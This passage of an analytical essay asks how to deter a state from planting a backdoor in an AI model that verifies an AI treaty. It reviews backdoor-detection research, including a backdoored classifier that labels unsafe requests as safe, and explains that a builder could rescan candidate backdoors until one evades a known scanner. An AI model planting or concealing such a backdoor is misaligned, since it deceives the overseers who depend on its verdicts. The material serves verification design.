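*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer effort. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 and had competing teams build detectors. Methods that examined only a model's weights were fast and worked best on small models when clean models were available for comparison, but they were much less effective on large models. Methods that worked backwards to find the input that triggers the hidden behaviour were more successful but needed far more computing. Detectors that worked on image models often failed on language models.

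The TrojAI teams also found that honest training can leave weaknesses that behave like backdoors. If most cows in a model's training images are on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and someone could exploit that as they would a planted trigger. Such weaknesses make it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one, which matters if the builder will be punished.

### When the auditor knows what to look for

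B already knows that A's backdoor is meant to pass off a forbidden training run as a permitted one. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) presents a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Like B, the auditors knew which bad behaviour to look for. They had the models' weights, but no training data and no clean version for comparison.

The simplest method for finding the planted trigger did best, while three more sophisticated searches never found it. In the simplest method, the auditors added each of about 24,000 pieces of text from the model's vocabulary to about 150 test inputs, then ranked the pieces by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

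However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves. The 50% is the chance of recognising a trigger that the auditor has already thought of trying. If A's signal is a long string of characters, the auditor has practically no chance of thinking of it. Hughes and colleagues say that the most dangerous triggers are probably not short pieces of text.

Some of the *ToxScreen* models are the closest in these studies to a treaty verifier. They label requests as safe or unsafe, and the backdoor makes them label unsafe requests as safe. In models of 1, 12 and 70 billion parameters, the planted trigger made the model label between 83% and 100% of unsafe requests as safe, and nothing on the list had a comparable effect on the clean versions. The largest model was no harder to catch this way than the smallest.

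The results for two other classifiers were much less clear. In one, 22 candidates ranked above the trigger. In the other, 97% of random candidates changed the verdict, so the trigger's first place meant nothing. Hughes and colleagues could discard most false candidates by measuring how each one affected the link between the model's weights and its behaviour. They also point out that a model whose verdict is so easy to change is suspicious in itself. B would have good reason to reject such a verifier but couldn't yet accuse A of sabotage.

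B might instead wait for A to use the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple detectors trained on activations could identify when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, without being given the trigger. They scored above 0.99, where guessing scores 0.5. If B could run such a detector alongside the verifier, B would not have to search for the trigger, because A would supply it. But these results come from a few deliberately constructed models, and the paper warns that the detector might fail on a different family of models or against a builder who knew about it.

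### Training data

Lamerton and Roger found that monitoring the training data worked better against secret loyalties than auditing the model's outputs. This supports B asking A for the training data. B could then replay the training to confirm that A had handed over the data it used.

There is much less evidence about this kind of access. TrojAI excluded the search for poisoned data because organisations that obtain a model from others often can't see how it was trained. Hughes and colleagues assume that the auditor has no data, since an attacker might have deleted it. B is in a better position than most customers because it can make disclosure a condition of the agreement. But none of these studies measures how often reviewers would find poisoned examples in the kind of data a treaty verifier would learn from.

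### A builder who can run the same tests

The most important difference between these experiments and B's problem is the opponent. Most of the researchers planted ordinary backdoors and then tried to find them, whereas A would design its backdoor to evade B's tests and could run any published test on the verifier before handing it over.

A scanner's average detection rate is a poor guide when the builder can run the scanner first. Suppose a scanner catches 36 of every 41 backdoors that a builder makes without considering the scanner. If the builder makes one after another, scans each, and keeps the first that passes, it needs about eight attempts on average. The scanner will then miss the backdoor in the delivered version, unless its results vary from one scan to the next. The builder doesn't need to understand the scanner or use any of the constructions that cryptographers have proved undetectable.

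B can respond by keeping some of its tests secret, or by storing the verifier and retesting it as methods improve, since A can't rehearse against a test that nobody has invented. Methods have improved quickly enough to make later detection a real risk for A. Khilar notes that in one earlier competition, searches for planted triggers recovered only about 16% of them, roughly what random guessing achieved. The rise from 16% to Microsoft's 88% only loosely indicates progress, because the two figures come from different kinds of backdoor.

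The small size of the test models is another problem. Most had 15 billion parameters or fewer, and TrojAI examined almost none above 7 billion. Khilar cites a detector that read only weights and scored a perfect 1.00 on models of 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 on models of 7 billion. In Hasan and Hossain's test, the two largest models were among the hardest to catch, with one success in 40 chains between them. *ToxScreen*'s classifiers show that detection doesn't always get harder with size, but nobody yet knows which pattern a large verifier would follow.

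None of these models did a verifier's work either. Labelling a request as unsafe means reading one short text, while checking a training run may mean reading code, data and weeks of activity logs. That gives A far more places to put a signal, and B may find it much harder to make realistic test cases.

Finally, none of the studies measures whether an auditor could trace a backdoor to its builder, which *d* also requires.

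### Which results could set a minimum for *d*

Three of the methods have results for both tampered and clean models. The samples are small, so the true rates could be quite different from the measured ones. The table gives 95% confidence limits, calculated separately for each rate.

| Study | Tampered models caught | True rate is at least | Clean models flagged | True rate is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
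| Hasan and Hossain | 5 of 6 | 42% | 1 of 6 | 58% |
| Microsoft, as reported by Khilar | 36 of 41 | 76% | None | Depends on the number tested |
| Khilar, with the correction for clean models | 14 of 14 | 81% | 0 of 6 | 39% |

Khilar's 81% is generous because the 14 backdoors used only six different triggers. Microsoft's 76% is the most useful of these figures. If it applied to A's verifier, and B could trace whatever it found, a penalty of about a third of A's gain would deter A, ignoring false alarms. A scanner that flags no clean models in one test may still flag some later, and Khilar's row allows a false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

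But these limits account only for chance in the choice of test models. They apply only if A's backdoor resembles the ones the researchers planted, and A would try to make sure it didn't. The limits could reasonably serve as minimum detection rates against a builder who used an ordinary backdoor in a small language model and didn't check it against the scanner, but they don't guarantee any chance of detection against a state that did check.

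Sheshadri and colleagues report 22.2% for their hardest models. This looks like a more cautious choice, since it comes from a large model and a fairly weak auditor. But it is also an average over many behaviours, and A needs only one behaviour that the auditor always misses.

B could get a more relevant figure by running its own contest. A skilled team would plant backdoors in copies of a similar verifier, and the auditors would examine these copies mixed with clean ones. The team would know the auditors' tools and have enough time and computing power to work around them. If the auditors found only 5 of 20 backdoors, B could still be 95% confident that they would find at least 10% of the backdoors this team could make. If A were no better than the team at hiding backdoors, a penalty of 9 times the gain would then be enough to deter A, again leaving false alarms aside. If the auditors found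 none of the 20, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 14%, so B would have no basis for setting a penalty.

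## What happened when cheating was discovered

B might find a minimum value for *d* by setting skilled backdoor builders against its own testers, but it can't find *P* that way. The penalty depends on what governments do after a discovery, perhaps years after they signed the treaty, and A will forecast their response for itself before deciding whether to plant a backdoor.

### Iklé's question

When the nuclear powers were discussing a test ban, the debate centred on how to detect secret explosions. Fred Iklé, a RAND analyst who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection doesn't deter a state unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He considered four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that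 restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and military measures that go further.

Iklé made the argument in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961), and *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) sets out his reasoning. Iklé thought world opinion was weak because people forget quickly. The injured government might also be reluctant to punish the violator because its other plans involving that country seem more important than one act of cheating. He thought economic and political sanctions would worry a cautious violator more than an adventurous one, and he doubted they would work without military backing.

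Restoring the military balance has a different weakness. If B finds the backdoor, throws out the verifier and catches up on the training it gave up under the agreement, A is roughly where it would have been without an agreement. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If A doesn't much value the agreement itself, *P* is about zero, and A's average gain from a backdoor is (1 − *d*)*G*, which is positive whenever *d* is below 100%.

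Deterrence has to come from measures that leave the violator worse off than before the violation. Iklé warned that these measures also burden the injured country, which must be ready to make a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race.

A may reasonably doubt that B would do this. Let *c* be the chance, in A's estimate, that B will actually impose the penalty after finding the backdoor. If discovery cancels the gain in any case, honesty pays when

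*d* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *cP*).

| Penalty B threatens (with *G* = 1) | *d* needed if A is sure of the penalty | If *c* is 50% | If *c* is 10% | If *c* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 99 | 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 9% |

In theory, B can make up for a low *c* by threatening a heavier penalty. But governments probably hesitate more over drastic measures than mild ones. If a penalty ten times as heavy is only a tenth as believable, threatening it deters cheating no better than threatening the lighter one.

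Roberts reconsidered Iklé's pessimism forty years later. By then the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many of which had standing commissions or regular conferences to deal with suspected violations. The UN Security Council had become the final judge under the main treaties. Governments had also learned more about sanctions. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, said sanctions helped bring about the 1994 nuclear deal.

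Roberts found few cases in which a violator had returned to compliance without a change of regime. Treaties with many members added a difficulty, because a violation may threaten only the violator's neighbours. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's cheating, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. Some allies also distrusted American evidence, although Roberts suspects that disputing it was sometimes more convenient than acting on it. States could also no longer always restore the balance by building the same weapons as the violator. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969 and was not going to rebuild them in response to Russia's cheating.

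B is better placed in some ways, because it is itself the injured party, needs no coalition to respond, and can resume training AI models if it has kept the means to do so.

### Five treaties

*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examined four violations that nobody now disputes. The table adds a fifth case, in which the United States accuses Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and Russia denies it.

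| Agreement | Violation | Time before exposure | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles Treaty, in force from 1920 | Germany secretly kept a general staff, trained reserves and developed tanks | Months for some violations, up to 15 years for others | Allied inspectors, and a German politician's speech | Threats of occupation, later concessions |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | The Soviet Union built a radar where the treaty forbade it | One or two years from the start of building | US intelligence | Six years of diplomatic pressure, then dismantling |
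| Iraq's ceasefire terms, 1991 | Iraq hid weapons programmes and filed false declarations | Months for the nuclear programme, about four years for much of the biological one | Inspectors, then a defection | Sanctions, air strikes, invasion in 2003 |
| North Korea's nuclear agreements, from the early 1990s | North Korea hid plutonium work and later a uranium programme | About a year for the first, several years for the second | International inspectors, then US intelligence | Aid in return for promises, later sanctions |
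| INF Treaty, 1987 | Russia tested a banned cruise missile, according to the United States | About six years, on the American account | US intelligence | Little public action, then US withdrawal in 2019 |

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk is the clearest test of Iklé's argument because the Soviet government expected the United States to find it. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. This one was over 700 km from the nearest border and faced the wrong way, and its receiver building was 270 feet tall. Former Soviet officials say a lawful site in the far north would have been difficult and expensive to build. They knew the Krasnoyarsk site broke the treaty, but they thought the United States would treat it as a technicality. So *d* was close to 100%, and they went ahead because they expected *P* to be close to zero.

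The Soviets underestimated American persistence. From 1983 to 1989, the United States rejected one compromise after another over the Krasnoyarsk radar, including a proposal to turn it into an international space centre. But Koch and colleagues find that the United States threatened few consequences and designed none specifically for the radar. In 1986, President Reagan responded to Soviet violations mainly by continuing weapons programmes already under way, although he also stopped observing the limits of an unratified strategic arms treaty. In March 1987 his administration called compliance with past agreements "an essential prerequisite" for new ones, but nine months later it signed the INF Treaty with the Soviet Union.

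In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. He wanted better relations with the West and more control over his own military, and these aims probably mattered at least as much as American pressure. Koch and colleagues count only this case, of the four, as a success, though the Soviet Union lost little more than a radar it had no right to build.

Heavier threats worked on Germany for a time. In 1920 and 1921 Britain and France threatened to occupy more German territory, and Germany met most of their demands. Inspectors had the right to go anywhere at any time, though German liaison officers usually warned the sites in advance. In December 1924 the inspectors reported a long list of continuing violations. But Britain wanted a stable Germany and thought the treaty too harsh, and even France was tiring of enforcement. The two countries signed a security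 pact with Germany in 1925, gave up part of the occupied Rhineland a few weeks later, and withdrew the inspectors in early 1927 with many violations unresolved.

In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former German head of government, told parliament about Germany's secret rearmament, including its cooperation with the Soviet Union. The Allies already knew most of it, and the speech didn't change their response. When Hitler openly rejected the military limits in 1935, Britain responded within months by agreeing to a German navy 35% the size of its own, which legitimised the submarines Germany had been building in secret.

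Iraq suffered by far the heaviest punishment, but its timing had little to do with which weapons Iraq still had. In 1991 Iraq denied having a nuclear weapons programme, and inspectors disproved this within months. It hid much of its biological programme until August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons industry, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials then hurried to release documents before he could reveal their contents. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed nearly all its banned weapons years earlier, mostly in 1991, without letting inspectors confirm it.

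The sanctions were severe, but they gave Saddam only a weak reason to be honest. A penalty deters cheating only if honesty avoids the penalty, and Saddam had some reason to doubt that it would. Roberts notes that American leaders hinted that sanctions would remain until he lost power, even if inspectors found Iraq free of banned weapons. Ordinary Iraqis also bore most of the hardship, and other members of the Security Council were eager to resume trade in Iraqi oil.

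North Korea was sometimes better off after it was caught. Its violations in the early 1990s led to the 1994 deal, which offered it energy and economic benefits in return for compliance. That deal collapsed in 2002 over the secret uranium programme, and in 2005 North Korea signed a similar one. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the United States tried further concessions. Koch and colleagues treat these responses as a failure of resolve, but Roberts reports that the 1994 deal was widely seen as the only alternative to a war that neither China nor Russia would support. A state can lower its own *P* if it can make punishment very dangerous for the punisher, and A, as a great power, could do so too.

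The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Its inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing such a missile. The Obama administration said it was considering economic and military responses, but took no public action. The Trump administration announced plans for a new sea-launched missile in 2018. Its final penalty was to leave the treaty in August 2019, which also freed Russia from the ban it was accused of breaking.

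These cases probably make penalties look weaker than they usually are. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they chose agreements that a state had violated. A state that expected a harsh response would have been more likely to comply, and so to be left out. We therefore can't conclude that threats seldom deter. But the cases do show that powerful governments with good evidence of cheating have often responded mildly, and A's advisers would surely point this out.

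Koch and colleagues suggest that differences in stakes and resolve may matter most. In three of their four cases, the violator generally cared far more about cheating than the others cared about stopping it. They also find two-party agreements easier to enforce than those with many parties. B has some reason for hope, since its agreement has only two parties and a backdoor in the verifier would threaten B directly. But a large *G* makes A more determined too.

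### Rigged cipher machines

Secret backdoors in security products are a closer precedent for a rigged verifier. The best-documented case is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that was one of the world's leading makers of encryption equipment. According to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020), the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, signed a secret agreement in 1970 to run the company together. They weakened the machines it sold to governments so that they could read those governments' messages. The Washington Post revealed, in an article reprinted by the Daily Herald, that the CIA's classified history calls the operation "the intelligence coup of the century".

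Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines, dates the joint ownership from 12 June 1970. Journalists published the full story nearly fifty years later, in February 2020. Their proof came from the agencies' leaked internal histories rather than from an inspection of the machines.

Customers had reason to be suspicious much earlier. Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, in 1992, and the Baltimore Sun published an account of the rigging in 1995. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, says that experts had long known about the backdoor and that only the documents were new. Yet the company stayed in business. According to the Washington Post, several governments suspended or cancelled their contracts after Bühler's arrest, but Iran soon resumed buying.

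The BND found the risk too great and sold its share to the CIA in June 1994. Coontz, writing for the magazine Coffee or Die, reports that the CIA kept the company until February 2018 and used profits from the operation to buy other technology firms. The Swiss government ordered an inquiry after the revelations of 2020, according to The Guardian (2020). By then the CIA had collected decades of intelligence and sold the company. It suffered some embarrassment, but there is no sign that its losses came close to its gains.

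### A random number standard

The second case involves a published mathematical method, so outsiders could study it from the start. Encryption depends on numbers that an eavesdropper can't predict. In 2006 the US standards agency, NIST, approved four methods for generating them, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted.

The generator uses two published constants. Anyone who chose them together could know a secret number that connects them. With that number and about 30 bytes of the generator's output, they could work out its internal state and predict all its later output. An outsider can't calculate the secret number from the constants, or tell whether anyone knows it.

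In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed at a cryptography conference that the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG might contain a backdoor. NIST had approved the generator about a year earlier, and it kept the generator in its standard despite the finding. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden described NSA efforts to weaken encryption standards. Within days NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG, and it later removed the generator from the standard. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

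The method's mathematical weakness is beyond dispute. Observers widely infer that the NSA deliberately planted a backdoor and kept the secret number, but the agency has never admitted it. A senior NSA official later called the agency's continued support for the method after 2007 "regrettable". Cryptographers lost some trust in NIST, and companies had to replace the method in their products. No foreign government is known to have imposed a penalty on the NSA comparable to the value of such a backdoor.

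The consequences also reached Juniper Networks, which used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls but with a constant of its own. In 2012 someone secretly replaced that constant with another. Whoever knew the matching secret number could then decode private traffic passing through the firewalls. Juniper found the change in a review of its code and announced it in December 2015. Independent researchers then reconstructed how the attack worked by comparing versions of the software.

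Juniper's technical inspection exposed the backdoor, but Juniper was the manufacturer and had full access to its own code. The inspection didn't establish who was responsible. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that people involved in Juniper's investigation blamed hackers linked to the Chinese government, but nobody has proved this in public.

Three known cases are too few to show how long a typical backdoor lasts. They also give too favourable a picture of discovery, because they exclude backdoors that nobody has exposed. They do suggest that discovery can happen in stages. Technical experts may first show that a backdoor is possible, and proof that someone planted it may come from a leak years later. For Dual_EC_DRBG, the gap between the two was six years, during which the suspected builder faced no penalty. Disputes over whether a flaw proves intent could delay B's response in the same way.

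A would be more exposed than the CIA in one respect, because everyone would know that A had built the verifier, whereas Crypto AG's customers didn't know who owned the company. Those customers also had no treaty with the United States that set a penalty for rigging the machines. B can agree on a penalty with A in advance, and would be unwise to rely on general outrage instead.

### Making the penalty credible

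Proposals for AI agreements often give much less attention to what happens after cheating is discovered than to detection. A recent example, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026), sorts the measures from eight proposals by whether they stop monitored chips from breaking the rules, keep new chips from escaping supervision, or find hidden ones. It explicitly leaves aside the institutions that would penalise violations. That is a sensible limit for a technical paper, but it means a state can't use the results to calculate whether it would gain from cheating.

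Under their scheme, authorities who discover hidden chips bring them under monitoring or dismantle them. This only restores the balance, which Iklé thought would deter poorly. If a state risks losing nothing more than the secret data centre itself, it has a good reason to try building one.

B could make a penalty more credible by keeping the means to respond. Suppose A's backdoor has let it train a forbidden model for six months. If B has let its research teams disperse and sold its spare chips, it can't catch up quickly, and its threat to resume training won't frighten A. B might therefore keep a reserve of chips under seal, with trained staff and tested plans for using them. But such a reserve also looks like preparation for breaking the agreement. Each side would probably want one, and each would have to let the other watch the seals.

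Koch and colleagues recommend that governments identify the likeliest violations and choose their responses before signing an agreement, and avoid drawing red lines they aren't prepared to enforce. They admit that this is politically awkward because governments don't like to announce that they expect a new partner to cheat.

An automatic clause spares B from gathering support after a violation. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a "snap-back" mechanism for UN sanctions. Once a participant complained of serious non-compliance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, so Iran's friends couldn't use it to block the penalty. Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned the following month. Governments still have to carry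 out a penalty even when the legal decision is automatic, and Russia and China refused to accept the sanctions as valid.

Some penalties could take effect without a further decision by governments. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill-switches for AI chips. If a neutral body held the switches, it could disable an agreed share of A's chips after a finding against A. But A would have to let someone else control part of its computing power, and it would worry about a backdoor in the switch just as B worries about one in the verifier.

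A deposit works on a similar principle. Before B installs the verifier, A would give something valuable to a neutral state, which would return it when the agreement ended. B then wouldn't need to take anything from A by force. But if *d* is 10% and discovery cancels the gain, the deposit has to be worth 9*G*. If *G* is a few months' commercial advantage worth $10 billion, A may be able to deposit the required $90 billion in money or chips. If *G* is a lasting military advantage, A probably has nothing worth nine times as much that it could deposit.

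The occupied Rhineland was a deposit of this kind. The Allies held the territory and could delay returning it if Germany failed to disarm. They postponed their first withdrawal, due in January 1925, by a year. Then they left with the violations unresolved, because they had come to value good relations with Germany more than full compliance. A deposit therefore needs a holder who won't be tempted to return it early for the sake of peace, and the rules should state exactly what A must do to get it back.

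The Allies' choice suggests that B's most serious problem may be that punishing A can end the agreement. In 1988 some US Defense Department officials wanted to declare the Krasnoyarsk radar a "material breach" of the ABM Treaty, which would have given the United States the right to end the treaty. The State Department objected, and the government never made the declaration. It wanted the Soviet Union to obey the treaty, and ending it would not have achieved that.

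In the illustrative payoffs from *The Manhattan Trap*, each state gets 10 from mutual restraint and 1 from a race. Suppose B discovers a backdoor in time and can replace the verifier. If B forgives A, it keeps its payoff of 10. If B can punish A only by leaving the agreement and starting a race, doing so reduces its payoff to 1. B might still do it to protect its reputation, but A could reasonably bet that it wouldn't. B's threat to leave is less believable the more it fears a race, because it then needs the agreement more.

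B would do better with penalties that leave the agreement in force. A could forfeit its deposit, lose the right to build any future verifier, and have to allow B's monitoring equipment into its data centres. The treaty could also allow B a fixed amount of training that it would otherwise forbid. None of these would hurt B much, so A would have more reason to expect B to impose them. But several would benefit B, giving it a motive to accuse A of planting a backdoor even if the evidence was weak.

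## False alarms, ambiguous evidence and blame

If B can profit from punishing A, an honest A has to worry about punishment too. B might mistake a quirk in A's code for a backdoor, or a third state might have planted a real one. A heavy penalty can deter A even when B is unlikely to discover a backdoor, but an honest builder who is wrongly accused faces the same penalty, which weakens A's reason to be honest.

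### Punishing an honest builder

When false alarms are possible, honest building costs A an average of α*P*, and honesty pays when

(*d* − α)*P* ≥ (1 − *d*)*G*.

A penalty deters A only to the extent that a backdoor raises A's chance of punishment, which it does by *d* − α. Penalties are therefore useless against undetectable backdoors, where *d* equals α. The table uses *G* = 1 and *d* = 10%.

| False alarm probability (α) | Penalty needed | Average loss to an honest A |
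|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 18 | 0.9 |
| 9% | 90 | 8.1 |
| 10% or more | No penalty is enough | – |

An α of 1% does little harm, but at 5% an honest A loses nearly as much on average as it would gain from a successful backdoor. A would then supply the verifier only if the agreement were worth more to it than that loss. The loss depends mainly on the ratio of *d* to α. If *d* were 1% and α were 0.1%, the penalty would have to be 110, but an honest A would lose only 0.11 on average, about the same as when *d* is 10% and α is 1%.

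False alarms also add up over a long agreement. If A issues an update every month for five years, and each audit has an independent 1% chance of condemning a clean update, an honest A has a 45% chance of at least one false conviction.

The same principle holds for cyberattacks, as Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) show in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. In their model, an attacker compares its gain with how much attacking raises the chance that the victim retaliates against it. They prove that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, because an attack then raises the chance of an alarm by more and the victim has more reason to believe each alarm and act on it.

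### What an alarm proves

Suppose that 5% of builders cheat, *d* is 10% and α is 1%. Of 10,000 builders, 500 cheat, and the inspectors catch 50 of them. The other 9,500 are honest, and the inspectors wrongly accuse 95. Only 50 of the 145 alarms are correct, or about one in three, although a cheater is ten times as likely as an honest builder to set one off.

B has only one builder to judge, so the 5% has to be B's own estimate of the chance that A would cheat. By Bayes' rule, B multiplies the odds of guilt before the alarm by the strength of the evidence. Here the odds start at 1 to 19 and the alarm multiplies them by 10, giving 10 to 19, or a 34% chance that A cheated. Reasoning just as correctly from the same alarm, an official who started at 1% would end at 9%, and one who started at 50% would end at 91%.

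O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, applies this rule to American arguments about Soviet compliance. In 1987 the Reagan administration listed twelve Soviet violations or likely violations, and the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, answered each charge. O'Neill finds that six of the disputes were mainly about facts, such as the size of underground nuclear tests, two were mainly about the wording of treaties, and two were about both. The Krasnoyarsk radar was the only case that both sides clearly agreed was a violation.

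A high detection rate doesn't settle such disputes. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 92.4% of inputs that triggered a backdoor and 9.93% of clean inputs. If one input in twenty triggered the backdoor, 33% of alerts would be correct, slightly fewer than in the example where *d* was only 10%.

Successful deterrence makes alarms even less convincing. If B's audits and penalties persuade A to build honestly every time, every alarm is false, and B has committed itself to punishing a builder it has every reason to think innocent. O'Neill objects on these grounds to Maschler's model, in which the inspector announces its policy in advance. Once the evidence is in, the inspector may do better to stay silent and save the treaty, so O'Neill won't assume it can keep its promise unless something forces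 it to. An automatic penalty would force it to, but if the penalty deterred all cheating, it would be applied only when A was honest.

### How a better test can leave more doubt

In the 1980s, American officials asked for verification systems that would leave little ambiguity about whether the Soviet Union was complying. O'Neill argues that this was the wrong aim, because improving a test also changes how the other side behaves. In his model, one state knows how much it would gain from cheating and decides whether to cheat. The other sees a test result of "guilty" or "innocent" and decides whether to accuse it. The table compares two tests.

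| | Original test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "guilty" result if the state cheated | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of a "guilty" result if it complied | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance that it cheated, given a "guilty" result | 63% | 50% |
| Chance that it cheated, given an "innocent" result | 50% | 3% |
| Average payoff to the observing state | 0.73 | 0.89 |

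A "guilty" result from the better test is much stronger evidence of cheating. But the observing state also knows that the other state is very unlikely to cheat against such a good test, and in this example that matters more. So the observing state is less sure what a "guilty" result means with the better test, even though cheating has fallen by more than three quarters.

The figure is exactly 50% because of the payoffs. The observing state gets 1 if the other complies and it stays silent, −1 if it misses a violation, and 0 if it accuses, whether rightly or wrongly. When a violation is 50% likely, it is indifferent between accusing and staying silent. With the better test, it accuses after 62% of "guilty" results. If it were any surer of a violation, it would accuse every time. The other state would then cheat less, which would make a "guilty" result less convincing again.

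A better test can even lead to slightly more cheating. In a second example, the new test cuts the chance of a false "guilty" result from 20% to 10% but raises the chance of a correct "guilty" result only from 44% to 46%. The observing state responds by accusing less readily. False accusations fall from 24% to 10% of the cases in which the other state complied. Cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%, but both states are better off.

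O'Neill chose these numbers to show what is possible, so we can't infer from them how often it happens. They do show that B shouldn't discard a test just because its alarms leave room for doubt. But that doubt is still a practical problem for deterrence. O'Neill's observing state can make an accusation on a 50% belief, while B would have to impose a penalty of perhaps ten times A's gain, and few governments would do that at 50% confidence.

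B can reduce the doubt by gathering more evidence after an alarm. O'Neill gives the example of a test ban in which seismic sensors detect a suspicious tremor and inspectors then drill at the site for radioactivity. The inspectors may miss some explosions, but they will almost never make a false accusation.

For B, the first stage might be a scanner that flags 40% of backdoored verifiers and 10% of clean ones. Engineers then study each flagged verifier. Suppose they find a hidden mechanism in 80% of those that have one, and wrongly believe they have found one in 2% of those that don't. In the table, *G* is again 1, and B puts the chance of cheating at 5% before the inspection.

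| | Scanner alone | Scanner, then engineers |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | 40% | 32% |
| α | 10% | 0.2% |
| Penalty needed | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Average loss to an honest A | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Chance that an accusation is right | 17% | 89% |

The second stage clears a fifth of the detected cheaters, but the penalty hardly has to rise. B gains much more from the fall in false accusations than it loses from the fall in *d*.

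Rating a verification system only by its chance of detecting violations makes little sense. In 1979 the US defense secretary, Harold Brown, described a scale on which a system had "high confidence" if it would detect at least 90% of violations. O'Neill points out that a government could score 100% by making an accusation every time.

### When the detector is too cautious

B's second stage worked because the engineers collected new evidence. If B has no new evidence to collect and just becomes more reluctant to make accusations, A may be free to cheat.

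*Fraud Detection and Deterrence in Electronic Voting Machines* (Vora and Kulkarni, 2023) analyses a game in which a manipulator can replace all the votes stored in a voting machine. A detector sees only the stored votes and can either accept the result or declare fraud, which cancels the election. The detector tries to miss as little fraud as possible while keeping false alarms below a fixed limit.

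Let *p* be the chance that the manipulator's candidate would win honestly. If the true votes give the candidate a win, the manipulator leaves them alone. If they don't, it replaces them with a winning set of votes, chosen at random in the proportions that honest elections would produce. A faked win then looks exactly like a real one, so the detector can only cancel some fraction of all wins. Real wins occur with probability *p*. If the detector may raise false alarms in at most a share γ of elections, the fraction it can cancel is γ/*p*, and the manipulator wins with probability 1 − γ/*p*. This is no better than its honest chance when

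γ ≥ *p*(1 − *p*).

| Honest chance of winning (*p*) | False alarms the detector must tolerate | Manipulator's chance of winning if the limit is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75% | 80% |
| 10% | 9% | 90% |
| 50% | 25% | 98% |
| 90% | 9% | 99% |

The requirement is highest in an even race, where the detector has to cancel half of all wins to remove the advantage of fraud. If false alarms are limited to 1%, a candidate who would win an honest race one time in twenty can win four times in five by cheating. Vora and Kulkarni also show that a hopeless candidate can become almost certain to win as the number of voters grows, if the detector's false alarm rate has to fall faster than the candidate's honest chances.

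A manipulator who is caught loses only the election, so a fine could add a further deterrent. In an even race with a limit of 1%, the detector cancels 2% of wins. A fine of 49 times the value of winning would remove any expected gain from faking a win, because 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 49 = 0. But an honest winner runs the same 2% risk of the same fine, so the expected value of an honest win would also fall to zero.

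If B sees only the verifier's verdicts, it is in the detector's position, because a "no violation" report from a backdoored verifier looks the same as one from an honest verifier. B can avoid this by examining what a backdoor might change, such as the code, weights and training records. Vora and Kulkarni's result is therefore a reason to demand that access before signing, but it doesn't prove that B must accept a 25% false alarm rate.

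### Other suspects

B may be right that the verifier contains a backdoor but blame the wrong party for it. Baliga and colleagues count blaming the wrong party as a third kind of error, alongside false alarms and missed attacks.

False alarms, ambiguous evidence and misplaced blame have all occurred in computer security. In 2018 the US Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to enter its voter database, but the intruders were hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired to run a test. The Stuxnet computer worm caused failures at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant that Iran spent more than a year blaming on faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs. In 1998 three teenagers in California and Israel carried out a series of intrusions that the US Defense Department attributed to Iraq. The department sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the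 attacks seemed to originate.

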